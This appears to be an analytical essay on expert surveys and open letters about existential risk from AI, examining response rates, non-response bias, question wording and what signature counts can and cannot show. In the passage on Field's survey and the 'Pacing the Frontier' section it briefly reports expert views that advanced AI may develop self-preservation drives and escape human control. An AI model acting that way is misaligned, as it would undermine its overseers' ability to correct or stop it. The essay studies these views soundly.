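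The meaning of those other answers is less certain. Karanam notes that few of the people who wrote about misuse said what kind they had in mind. Somebody who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus might well have written "malicious use", and engineered viruses are among the standard routes to catastrophe. In ESPAI, 73% of respondents thought that AI helping dangerous groups to make such tools deserved substantial or extreme concern. But it would be wrong to count all these answers as hidden fears of catastrophe. The person who wrote the London team's main example of malicious use explicitly says they are not worried about a superintelligent AI that goes rogue.

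Another result from the London survey supports its authors' reading. About half of the respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, though the team left the term undefined. Only 5% of this group named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

### People who declined to answer

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was among the roughly 20,000 people whom AI Impacts invited to take its survey in 2023. He declined after reading the questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them take "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". For some questions, respondents had to assume that machines will outperform people at every task, which not every AI researcher accepts. He argues that almost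 any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion.

The objection applies to the question about five outcomes, which asks respondents to assume that such machines will exist. Someone who gives the machines a 10% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, puts the risk from them at about 0.5%. The three extinction questions, as worded, do not include this assumption, and their medians were no lower, so the assumption alone cannot explain the 5%.

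Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, regretted answering the survey. He complained that it invited speculation about extinction without specifying how extinction would happen. That is a reasonable complaint about the general version of the question, but the loss-of-control version did specify a cause, and its median was twice as high. A more specific survey might have been better, but it might not have produced lower estimates.

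Dietterich's refusal also suggests a non-response bias that better questions would not fix, since other people who find talk of extinction foolish may have declined to take part too. Grace has given a long, three-part reply to this concern.

Her first reply is that 95% of the people who answered at least one question reached the last page, and that 96% of those who saw the average question answered it. AI Impacts calculates that the medians would still be 5% even if the people who dropped out or skipped questions had been the least worried of all. Dietterich, however, is an example of the people who leave before answering anything. Grace estimates that they make up about 15% of those who looked at the questions, and adds that they could see only the first three pages, of which only the third mentions extinction. On the question about five outcomes, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad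 outcome at least a 5% chance. Under the least favourable assumption, that everyone who looked and left would have given it less than 5%, that share would drop to about 49% and the median would be slightly under 5%.

The survey invitation did not mention risk, so people should have found it hard to accept or refuse because of their views on extinction. But it linked to earlier rounds of the survey and gave some of the organisers' names and affiliations, so anyone who knew of AI Impacts could have guessed that the survey would ask about risk. Grace allows that AI safety researchers were probably keener than others to reply, and says that a handful wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. Only about 10% of all respondents had thought a great deal about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, though, and those who had hardly thought about them also gave a median of 5%.

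In 2022, Grace varied the affiliation shown on the invitations. Some carried the name or logo of the University of Oxford, some that of MIRI, and some showed no affiliation. Response rates for the different logos were all 8% or 9% before reminders. Grace says this was not a careful experiment, since other parts of the invitation changed at the same time, but expects a strong effect would have shown.

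Critics had also questioned the 2023 survey's funding, which came from Open Philanthropy, a funder with links to effective altruism. Grace answers that such work is easy to fund, so there is little reason to please a funder, and that much of the money went to respondents, which was meant to reduce bias. AI Impacts has at least published enough detail for others to check its work.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics, whose authors work on harms such as discrimination. She received an invitation anyway but ignored it, as she generally does when strangers send her extra work, and guessed that the survey would attract junior people who get less email. Her guess fits what Grace and colleagues found when they looked up 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Authors with at least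 1,000 citations were only 69% as likely to reply as the average author.

Company staff were 61% as likely to reply, and women 66%. These gaps probably had little effect on the overall median of 5%, because respondents in companies and universities gave the same median and women made up only about a tenth of the sample. Authors in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply. Respondents who had studied there gave a median of 10%, so more replies from Asia might have raised the overall figure. But the team could compare only what it could find online, such as a person's employer, citations and region, which would not reveal a reason for declining like Dietterich's.

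### What the missing answers could change

The two teams report different response rates for the London survey. AI Impacts gives 4%, against 15% for its own survey, ESPAI, while O'Donovan and colleagues give 7.6%. Both figures for the London survey are correct. The higher one counts the 7,595 people who started it, and the lower one counts the 4,260 whose answers the London team analysed (about 4.3%). The 7.6% is the fairer comparison for ESPAI's 15%, which includes everyone who entered any answer. Among people who reached the end, the rates are about 14% for ESPAI and 5.3% for the London survey. ESPAI's response rate was two to three times as high, depending on the measure.

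AI Impacts also complained that the London team had discarded a fifth of its completed surveys and had not made clear how it chose its population. The March 2026 paper addresses most of this by giving the archive categories and dates, and by saying that the team kept completed surveys from people who had ticked "yes" on the consent form. It lacks the comparison of respondents with non-respondents that AI Impacts made, and says that some self-selection is likely. An unpaid survey from a centre for responsible innovation may well appeal most to researchers who already care about AI's effects on society.

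In both surveys, only a small minority of the people invited replied. About 15% of the authors ESPAI invited responded, and about half of those put the chance of extinction or something similar at 5% or more. The share of all invited authors who hold that view could therefore be anywhere from about 7.5%, if none of the nonrespondents share it, to about 92.5%, if all of them do. Any narrower claim about the field depends on an assumption about the people who didn't reply.

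Nonresponse could distort the London result even more. Only 3.7% of the people invited wrote down a worry, and 3.4% of those named existential risk. If everyone invited had answered, the share naming it could have been anywhere from about 0.1% to 96%.

The ends of these ranges are implausible, so it is more useful to ask how much more likely worried people would have to be to reply than unworried people for a survey to be badly wrong. Suppose that only a quarter of all AI authors would put the risk at 5% or more. Of the 100 invited, 25 would then hold that view and 75 would not. Since 7.5 from each group replied, the response rates would be 30% and 10%, so worried authors would have had to reply at three times the rate of everyone else.

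A gap nearly that large occurred in the LEAP panel, where people with ties to effective altruism responded at about 2.4 times the rate of the others. But those people had a strong commitment to the subject. An author who thinks that 5% sounds about right has no such commitment, and ESPAI's invitation gave little hint of the topic. Non-response seems more likely to have inflated ESPAI's figures a little than to have produced them, but this is a judgement about how people behave that can't be confirmed from the survey.

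### Smaller counts, and the age of the figures

Two other surveys asked about AI's risks and benefits in general, which avoided the argument over probabilities. O'Donovan and colleagues describe one by Luye Bao and colleagues (2025), who wrote to authors listed in a database of scientific journals and got 2,352 replies, a response rate of 8%. They sorted people by their pattern of answers. The largest group of scientists, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, so a single scale from optimist to pessimist would describe them badly. Among the public, 21% saw both. About a tenth of the scientists were classed as sceptical of AI, compared with a quarter of the public.

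The other was a survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), which compared the public with 1,013 people it called AI experts, a phrase the London team puts in quotation marks. The experts were more optimistic than the public about AI, but both groups wanted more regulation.

All these figures date from when the surveys were taken, and AI has advanced quickly since. In 2023, ESPAI's respondents expected it would take another 22 years for AI to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals, but progress has been far faster than that. AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and said the results were "coming soon".

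Newer answers might not show more worry, even though LEAP's experts thought rapid progress much more dangerous than slow progress. Between ESPAI's 2022 and 2023 rounds, the year by which respondents gave machines an even chance of outperforming people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. But the median answers to the extinction questions did not change, and the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%.

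## What signatures on public statements show

Both large surveys were published with the number of people invited, so readers can work out how far the missing answers might change the result. With a public statement, the organisers publish the names of people who agreed, but there is no option to record disagreement, so readers can't tell how many people read the text and refused to sign.

Suppose one organiser sends a statement to 600 researchers, another sends a different one to 10,000, and each collects 500 signatures. The two lists look equally impressive, although 83% of the people asked signed the first statement and 5% signed the second. Organisers rarely report how many people they approached, and if anyone on the internet can sign, that number means little. They also want signatures, so they have a reason to remove any clause that would put people off. The resulting list has no dissenters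 and looks like a consensus, whatever the rest of the field believes.

### The two letters of 2023

The most famous list of signatures is on the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), or the pause letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not stop quickly. One passage mentioned propaganda and lost jobs alongside the loss of control of civilisation, so people with quite different worries could each find theirs in the letter.

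According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the institute's staff wrote the letter after consulting the heads of several campaigning organisations and a few AI experts, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Everyone else first heard of it when asked to sign. The FAQs also state that not all signatories fully agreed with the letter.

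Anyone could sign the letter through a web form, and pranksters added false names. Gorrell reports in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today* that fake signatures from Bill Gates and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, were at the top of the list before its official release. Altman's name reappeared after the institute removed it. Asia Business Daily's *'Letter Urging AI Development Halt with Musk Participation'... Controversy over 'Fake Signatures'* also lists fake signatures from Xi Jinping and Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who publicly opposed the letter. The institute stopped displaying new names while it caught up on verification, and said it had directly verified those near the top.

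The pause letter's page now shows 31,810 signatures, but *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023) reported more than 50,000 within two months. The difference may be names that never passed the checks. Fortune (2023) described the first 1,100 or so signatories as "prominent technologists and artificial intelligence researchers", a broad group that included a co-founder of Pinterest.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the much shorter *Statement on AI Risk*, a single 22-word sentence stating that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It contains no probability, date or policy, so someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand can sign it as honestly as someone who puts it at one in two. Altman had not signed the pause letter, where pranksters forged his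 name, but he did sign this statement. A person's absence from one list is therefore poor evidence that they are not worried.

The organisers confirmed signatories by email or personal contact and labelled each name either "AI Scientists" or "Other Notable Figures". They listed the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic as AI scientists, along with Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of boundary work between AI ethics and AI safety. The other notable figures include Altman and Joseph Sifakis, who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

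The headline of the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) mentioned only "Top AI Scientists" and described them as warning of a risk "on Scale with Nuclear War". The signatories had agreed that the two risks deserve similar priority, which is a weaker claim than that they are similar in size. The release also noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, though organisers seldom mention who is missing. TIME wrote of "hundreds of other AI scientists and experts" making "their most unified statement yet". DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) described the same people as "AI researchers, executives, experts, and other personalities".

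### Why experts signed the pause letter

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec wrote their study for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). They emailed the first hundred signatories of the pause letter whose email addresses were public, and nearly every early signatory from MIT. Of the 143 people they wrote to, 37 contributed and 21 gave interviews. These were mostly experts whom the Future of Life Institute had approached before publication and whose names gave the letter its authority.

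Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes described in parts of the letter. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

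These signatories wanted the letter to draw attention. Baeza-Yates expected the famous names to give it public impact. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, wanted regulators to act, and the neuroethicist Peter Reiner thought the letter gave companies some justification for being cautious. When asked what troubled them about AI, most of the signatories mentioned job losses. They also talked about misinformation, fraud, weapons and the power of a few companies.

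A few signatories did fear extinction. One of them, James Koppel, argued that nobody should pursue powerful AI if it has even a 1% chance of wiping out humanity. Someone who holds that view can sign because they fear extinction and still think it very unlikely.

Struckman and Kupiec's paper did not go through peer review, and they admit to a small sample with "unabashed sampling bias". About three-quarters of the people they wrote to did not contribute, and signatories with reservations may have been the most eager to explain themselves. So we can't use their study to estimate what share of all the signatories feared catastrophe. It does show that some well-qualified people signed without sharing that fear, so we can't assume that everyone who signed feared it. The signatories they heard from did agree that companies were developing AI too fast.

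### Wider and narrower lists

The Future of Life Institute's next big statement, in October 2025, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute wanted a broad range of signatories, and they included Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, five Nobel laureates, a retired chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Prince Harry and the political strategist Steve Bannon. Members of the public could sign too. The Center for AI Safety reported more than 50,000 signatures that autumn, and the institute's website now shows 134,015. One early reader, plex (2025), reported in *Statement on Superintelligence* that a second sign-up page, run by another organisation, seemed to check names less strictly and feed the same total.

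The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes its president, Max Tegmark, as saying that "experts want to ban it". In the same release, Stuart Russell, one of the experts who signed, calls the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) fairly describes the signatories as "scientists and other public figures". The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025) calls the early signatories technology leaders in its headline, but "AI experts and public figures" in its first sentence.

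The prohibition would end only when there was strong public support and a "broad scientific consensus" that superintelligence would be safe and controllable. The text does not specify whose agreement would count as a consensus. If governments ever adopted the prohibition, when companies could resume building superintelligence could depend on whether the consensus had to be among machine-learning authors or AI safety researchers.

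The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), published on 28 July 2026, were a much narrower group, all employees of frontier AI companies. One early count found 1,171 of them, and by 4 August the number had passed 1,300, according to *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), from Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office. They warned of a real risk that AI that automates AI research will advance faster than people can understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing that research, but did not ask anyone to slow down now.

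Supporters of this statement have openly discussed how its wording attracted signatures. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, praises the organisers for separating preparation from action, choosing "pacing" over "pause", and not spelling out the danger of extinction. Nate Soares of MIRI, an institute known for its pessimism, criticised the same features in a clause-by-clause review. He thinks a reader could take "address emerging risks" to mean that summer's hacking incidents, while a signatory could mean machines that replace humanity. thezvi agrees that the phrase is deliberately ambiguous and thinks this was the right choice.

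The signatories' comments show that the wording accommodated a range of views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which survival depends on slowing down. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis. Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, also signed.

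Signing also did not mean defying an employer. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signatories commented in a personal capacity, but some were agreeing with a text their own company had helped to write. The list is therefore weaker evidence than a staff revolt would be.

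*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) called the signatories "AI workers" and quoted the founder of a watchdog group, who saw "strong consensus". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) called them "AI insiders", and the headline *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) described them all as researchers. A copy of the list saved on the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), includes a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer as well as the chief scientists. Some coverage also changed what the signatories had requested, as in ABC7's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026).

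In September 2026, more than twenty people put their names to a paper rather than a petition. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens if AI takes over the work of improving AI. The group includes Hinton, Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, an economist and a philosopher. Olson (2026) reports in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that they warn a year's worth of progress could occur within weeks, but think this is far from certain because shortages of computing power or diminishing returns could prevent it.

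People who put their names to a paper take responsibility for an argument that others can check step by step, so their names count for more than signatures on a request. But a reader still can't turn the number of authors into a probability. Adding this group to the earlier lists would also be a mistake, because many of the same people appear again. Bengio's name is on all of these texts except the one reserved for company staff. Dawn Song signed the 2023 extinction statement as a professor at Berkeley and the July 2026 statement as a vice-president at Meta, then appeared on the September paper as a Berkeley professor again. A careless count would treat her as two people, an academic and an industry insider who agree.

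### The missing denominator

*Pacing the Frontier* is the easiest of these lists to convert into a share of employees who signed, because its signatories all had to work for AI companies. On the evening of publication, Andrew Trask, an AI researcher, divided the number of signatures from each of three employers by its LinkedIn staff count, and thezvi reprinted the results.

| Employer | Signatures | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
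|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |
| Total | 1,095 | 26,259 | 4.2% |

Dividing 1,171 signatures by the same headcount gives 4.5%. This is slightly too high, since some signatories work at Meta or smaller companies missing from the table.

The choice of headcount affects the share far more than this correction does. The Google signatories include a security officer for media clients at Google Cloud, so the statement was evidently open to people well outside the AI laboratory. Google and Meta together employ more than 200,000 people, and if all of them could have signed, the share who did falls to about half of 1%. But perhaps only the people who build the most advanced models should count. If there were 5,000 of them and 800 had signed (both numbers are invented), the share would be 16%.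 thezvi makes a similar point about seniority, noting that far more than 4% of the best-known people at these companies signed.

These percentages don't measure agreement, because the other 95% or so include people who disagreed, people who never saw the text, and people who agreed but did not want their name on it. The last group may be large, because 267 of the first 1,134 signatories asked to remain anonymous. Anthropic's share is three times OpenAI's, which might mean that its staff worry more, or that they found it easier to sign after their chief executive and several co-founders had.

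You can't tell from the number or share of people who signed what probability of catastrophe the whole group would give, because very different beliefs can produce the same number of signatures. Suppose all 26,259 people in the table put the chance at 1%, and 1,171 of them sign because they think even 1% deserves a plan. The median and mean estimates are then both 1%. If instead 1,171 people put the chance at 50% and sign, while everyone else puts it at zero, the median is zero and the mean is about 2.2%. If everyone puts it at 50% but only 1,171 dare to sign, the median and mean are both 50%.

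### Lists on the other side

People who reject the warnings have collected signatures too. In July 2023 BCS, the British professional body for computing, published an open letter in which more than 1,300 people called AI a force for good and denied that it is an existential threat to humanity. BCS's chief executive took this as a sign that the country's technology community did not believe in the nightmare scenarios. But BCS had around 70,000 members, so the signatories would have been about 2% of the membership even if all of them had belonged to it. The letter had roughly as many names as *Pacing the Frontier* did three years later, but that does not mean the two cancel out.

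The first item in the pause letter's list of supporting research is a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, the Hugging Face scientist who ignored AI Impacts' invitation. Within days of the letter's release, the four published a joint statement against it. They objected that talk of powerful future minds distracted from the harm companies were already doing, for instance by exploiting workers. Yet they wanted more regulation and agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks for synthetic media. Sorting researchers into worried and unworried by which letter they signed would therefore misclassify these four.

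The best-known example of how signature counts can mislead is a petition about climate change. From 1998 Arthur Robinson, a chemist who ran a small private institute in Oregon, circulated a petition denying that there was convincing evidence that greenhouse gases would cause catastrophic warming. It gathered 31,487 names, almost as many as the pause letter now displays, and campaigners cited them as 31,000 scientists who rejected the consensus on global warming. Anyone with a bachelor's degree in science, engineering or medicine could sign, and the organisers counted 39 climatologists among the signatories. Well over ten million Americans were eligible, so at most about 0.3% of them signed. Studies of published climate research, meanwhile, found overwhelming agreement that humans are warming the planet.

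Hoaxers got a member of the Spice Girls onto an early version of the Oregon Petition, but most of the names belonged to real people with real degrees. Hardly any of those degrees were in the relevant subject, so stricter identity checks would not have fixed the petition. The open letters on AI share this weakness when judged by their six-figure totals, which consist mainly of people with no special knowledge of AI. Their most prominent signatories have much stronger credentials. Those who signed the 2023 extinction statement include Hinton and Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists. They also include both people who wrote the standard textbook on AI, and co-authors of the standard textbooks on deep learning and reinforcement learning.

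These names refute the claim that no serious researcher is worried about human extinction from AI. One counterexample is enough, so it doesn't matter how many people refused to sign or never saw the text. The pause letter would be weaker evidence, given what Struckman and Kupiec found about motives, but the extinction statement has no clause about jobs or propaganda that might have been a signatory's real concern. Several signatories have also explained their own fears at length, and others have since issued individual warnings, as the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano did in Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026).

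## How much of the gap comes from who is counted

A list of signatures does not give a probability, so anyone measuring the gap between groups of experts has to go back to the surveys. The Summit's attendees gave a median of 25%, and ESPAI's machine-learning authors gave 5%. The two groups were very different, but so were the surveys. At least seven things can push two published figures apart:

- the people whom the organisers invited
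- the outcome (extinction or permanent disempowerment from any cause at the Summit, only from AI in ESPAI)
- the time limit (2100 for the Summit, 100 years or none for ESPAI)
- the wording, including any examples that come with the question
- which of the invited people replied
- the date (February 2026 for the Summit, October 2023 for ESPAI)
- the choice between median and mean

On ESPAI's 100-year question, Grace and colleagues report a mean of 14.4%, nearly three times the median. The mean among safety leaders at the Summit was 34%. The safety leaders' estimate is therefore five times the ESPAI respondents' when comparing medians, but only 2.4 times when comparing means. The gap is about 20 percentage points either way.

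### One question, different people

The effect of who is counted is easiest to study where everyone answered the same question. ESPAI's respondents said how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", meaning it had come up in a few conversations at most, gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median of 9%. Counting only this second group would have nearly doubled AI Impacts' headline figure.

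Counting only respondents with 20 years or more in their field would have lowered the share who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance from 58% to 48%. Counting only those with over 10,000 citations would have lowered it to 56%.

One table in the paper suggests that prior thought has a much larger effect. In it, 71% of the people who had thought a lot put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. But Grace and colleagues also report a median of 5% for both groups on that question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. The 71% doesn't fit the overall results either, so it is safer to rely on the medians.

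Another team put ESPAI's general extinction question to 241 language models from 33 developers. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the models' median was twice the surveyed authors', and that the middle 90% of the models' estimates ran only from 3.5% to 15.8%. Replacing the human experts with language models thus made about as much difference as counting only the surveyed authors who had thought a lot about the subject.

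The forecasting tournament of 2022 produced a much bigger gap. All its participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, in the same months, so neither the question nor the date can explain the gap. The median was 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, 2% among specialists in nuclear and biological risks, 3% among AI experts and 4.75% among 15 specialists in existential risk generally. The groups were small, and the margins of error for the three kinds of specialist overlap so much that their order means little. The superforecasters' margin, from 0.10% to 0.75%, barely overlaps with any of them. A reader who trusts the superforecasters will get an estimate about an eighth of the AI experts' figure.

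### Does study raise concern, or concern lead to study?

The better-informed group deserves more weight if learning the arguments makes people more worried, but not if worried people are just more likely to read about the subject. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish between these explanations from their comparison.

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, partly to find out why experts disagree. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors from one of the conferences that ESPAI also used, along with about 100 PhD students and some 20 LinkedIn contacts. Most of the safety researchers came from a Cambridge fellowship in AI safety. Field was a fellow there, and the fellowship also funded the survey.

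Field found two clusters of opinion. People in the first saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to believe that future systems will have no goals of their own, that we can turn them off if they misbehave, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the second saw advanced AI as an agent that may escape control, and expected it to develop a drive for self-preservation. Field measured familiarity with AI safety by how well respondents said they knew some of its terms, and found that the least familiar people worried least.

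One of these terms was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% of the experts knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves 16% who knew a little about it. At least 37% had therefore heard of it, and probably a good many more. The abstract understates this by reporting that only 21% "had heard of" the term.

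Field argues that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it, but the correlation behind this argument is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief.

The few safety researchers in the sample could have produced most of that correlation. All nine of their published average scores are multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them rated the statements. They rejected the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated much more firmly than any other group, averaging 1.57 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry staff. If those seven also knew the term well, as one would expect, the correlation would be roughly −0.2 even if familiarity made no difference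 among the other respondents.

People may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is close to what the term means. 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The safety researchers were less familiar with some standard machine-learning concepts, so a test of machine-learning vocabulary would have made them look like the uninformed group.

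Field also tested more directly whether study raises concern, by giving each person one of four short texts at random. Three warned of danger from technology, and the fourth was a magazine article about AI that did not mention existential risk. Respondents became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence against such an effect, because the reading took less than five minutes and only 87 people continued past it.

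Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that the tournament's four months of discussion barely changed either side's views, even with incentives to share the best arguments.

There is some evidence that concern leads people to the subject. Before a public event at Harvard University, the audience answered a question adapted from ESPAI's. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5% and a median in the 40% to 60% band, compared with a mean of 16.2% among ESPAI's respondents. People who already fear AI are probably more likely to spend an evening hearing about it. But the paper lists other possible reasons for the difference, including a small change to the question, the use of bands instead of free answers, and more than two years of progress in AI. Some of the audience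 may also have become worried through earlier reading.

Both explanations could be partly true, and they could even work against each other. If worried people take up the subject and then lower their estimates as they learn more, the well-read would still look more worried than average. To rule this out, researchers would have to assign people at random to months of study. Among machine-learning authors, the difference is fairly small anyway, at 5% against 9%.

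### The same people, different questions

Changing the question can matter as much as changing the people. The tournament's superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by 2100, but about a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity. The AI experts gave 3% and 12%. In both groups, the estimate for catastrophe was four or five times the estimate for extinction. If a sceptic quotes the superforecasters on extinction and a worried person quotes the experts on catastrophe, their figures will differ 30-fold (0.38% against 12%), even though the two groups differ only six- to eightfold on either question.

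Such mismatches are common when people collect estimates from individuals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists ESPAI's 14.4% alongside figures from well-known people, such as 10–20% for Geoffrey Hinton and 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many of these people give no time limit, and that some use "doom" to mean extinction while others include disempowerment.

A 100-year limit made little difference to the estimates in ESPAI. The mean probability of extinction or disempowerment was 14.4% within 100 years and 16.2% with no limit, and the median was 5% for both. Presumably most respondents thought that if AI causes such a disaster, it will do so within 100 years. A ten-year limit would make a larger difference.

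The largest effect of wording is the near-millionfold drop in college graduates' estimates mentioned earlier, which Karger's team published in 2023. According to AI Impacts, the graduates who gave the low estimates had both read examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and been required to answer in the form "1 in X". A millionfold drop would turn an estimate of 5% into 1 in 20 million.

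The examples and the answer format changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. Examples of tiny risks may make people think in tiny numbers, while asking for a percentage may make them think in whole numbers between 0 and 100. It is hard to say which answer is closer to what people believe, or whether they have any settled belief on the question.

Grace has three replies. As far as she knows, researchers have seen this effect only once. Even if it is real, the lower answers may be no more reliable than the usual ones. And people who had thought longest about AI risk would have come across comparisons with other rare events on their own, so if such comparisons lowered estimates so much, these people should give much lower figures. In ESPAI, they gave similar or slightly higher figures.

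Her first two replies are fair. The third is weaker because of the selection problem that Grace and colleagues themselves point out. Someone who compared AI with lightning, decided that the risk was negligible and stopped thinking about it might now be among those who report little thought. Her replies give some reason to doubt that AI researchers would react as strongly as the graduates did, but repeating the experiment on them would be the best way to find out. If the effect on AI researchers were even a thousandth as large, their estimates would fall by a factor of nearly a thousand, more than any gap between the medians of the groups compared so far.

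Estimates can differ more than twofold even between surveys that ask similar people similar questions. In 2019 another team asked authors from two of ESPAI's conferences to divide 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. Grace and colleagues report that the median for "extremely bad" was 2%. In AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median was 5% each time. The reason for the difference is unclear.

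### What happens when the groups are mixed

Suppose a surveyor builds a panel of 1,000 people from two groups. The safety leaders answer as the Summit's attendees did, and the machine-learning authors answer as ESPAI's respondents did on the 100-year question. Since the two questions were different, this only illustrates how the composition of a panel affects its result. If *s* is the safety leaders' share of the panel, then

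pooled mean = *s* × 34% + (1 − *s*) × 14.4%

With 2% safety leaders, this gives 0.68% + 14.11%, or about 14.8%. The median can't be calculated this way, because it depends on how many people on the panel answered above or below each value. The published results are detailed enough to narrow down the median.

| Safety leaders on the panel | Pooled mean | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 5% |
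| 2% | 14.8% | 5% |
| 20% | 18.3% | About 10% |
| 50% | 24.2% | Between 10% and 20% |
| All | 34% | 25% |

If safety leaders make up 2% of the panel, there are 20 of them, and none answers below 5%. Adding them moves the median up by only about ten places in the ranking of authors' answers. Those answers cluster on round numbers, so the next ten authors almost certainly answered 5%, the same as the median before the leaders were added.

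If leaders make up 20% of a panel of 1,000 people, the panel has 200 leaders and 800 authors. About 470 of the 800 authors would answer below 10%, since 41% of ESPAI's respondents answered 10% or more. Fewer than 50 of the leaders would answer below 10%, because three-quarters of the Summit's attendees answered 14% or more. Between 470 and 520 people are therefore below 10%, so the median, at about the 500th person, is 10% or slightly less. The same method gives the range for an evenly divided panel.

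The mean rises by about 0.2 percentage points for each 1-point increase in the share of safety leaders. The median stays the same at first, then jumps to the next common answer. When safety leaders make up 20%, the median has doubled, while the mean has risen by only about a quarter.

People often recommend the median because a few extreme answers cannot distort it. If the 20 safety leaders in the first panel all answered 99%, the mean would rise to about 16%, but the median would still be 5%. However, an organiser can still shift the median by inviting many more people from one side.

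The formula can also be used to estimate the effect of non-response. In the LEAP panel, people with ties to effective altruism made up 14% of those invited and 28% of those who replied. If they all answered like the Summit's attendees and everyone else answered like ESPAI's respondents, this doubling would raise the mean from about 17% to about 20%. That increase matters, but it is much smaller than the difference between inviting a field's leaders and inviting everyone who publishes.

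### How much of the gap the boundary explains

The comparisons that change one thing at a time, or nearly so, give a rough idea of how much each cause can do.

| What changes | Who answered | Estimates | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: little thought or a lot | ESPAI authors | 5% and 9% (medians) | 1.8 |
| People: superforecasters or AI experts | Tournament participants, on extinction | 0.38% and 3% (medians) | 8 |
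| Outcome: extinction or more than 10% of people dead | Tournament's AI experts | 3% and 12% (medians) | 4 |
| Cause: AI or anything | Tournament experts, on catastrophe | 12% and 20% (medians) | 1.7 |
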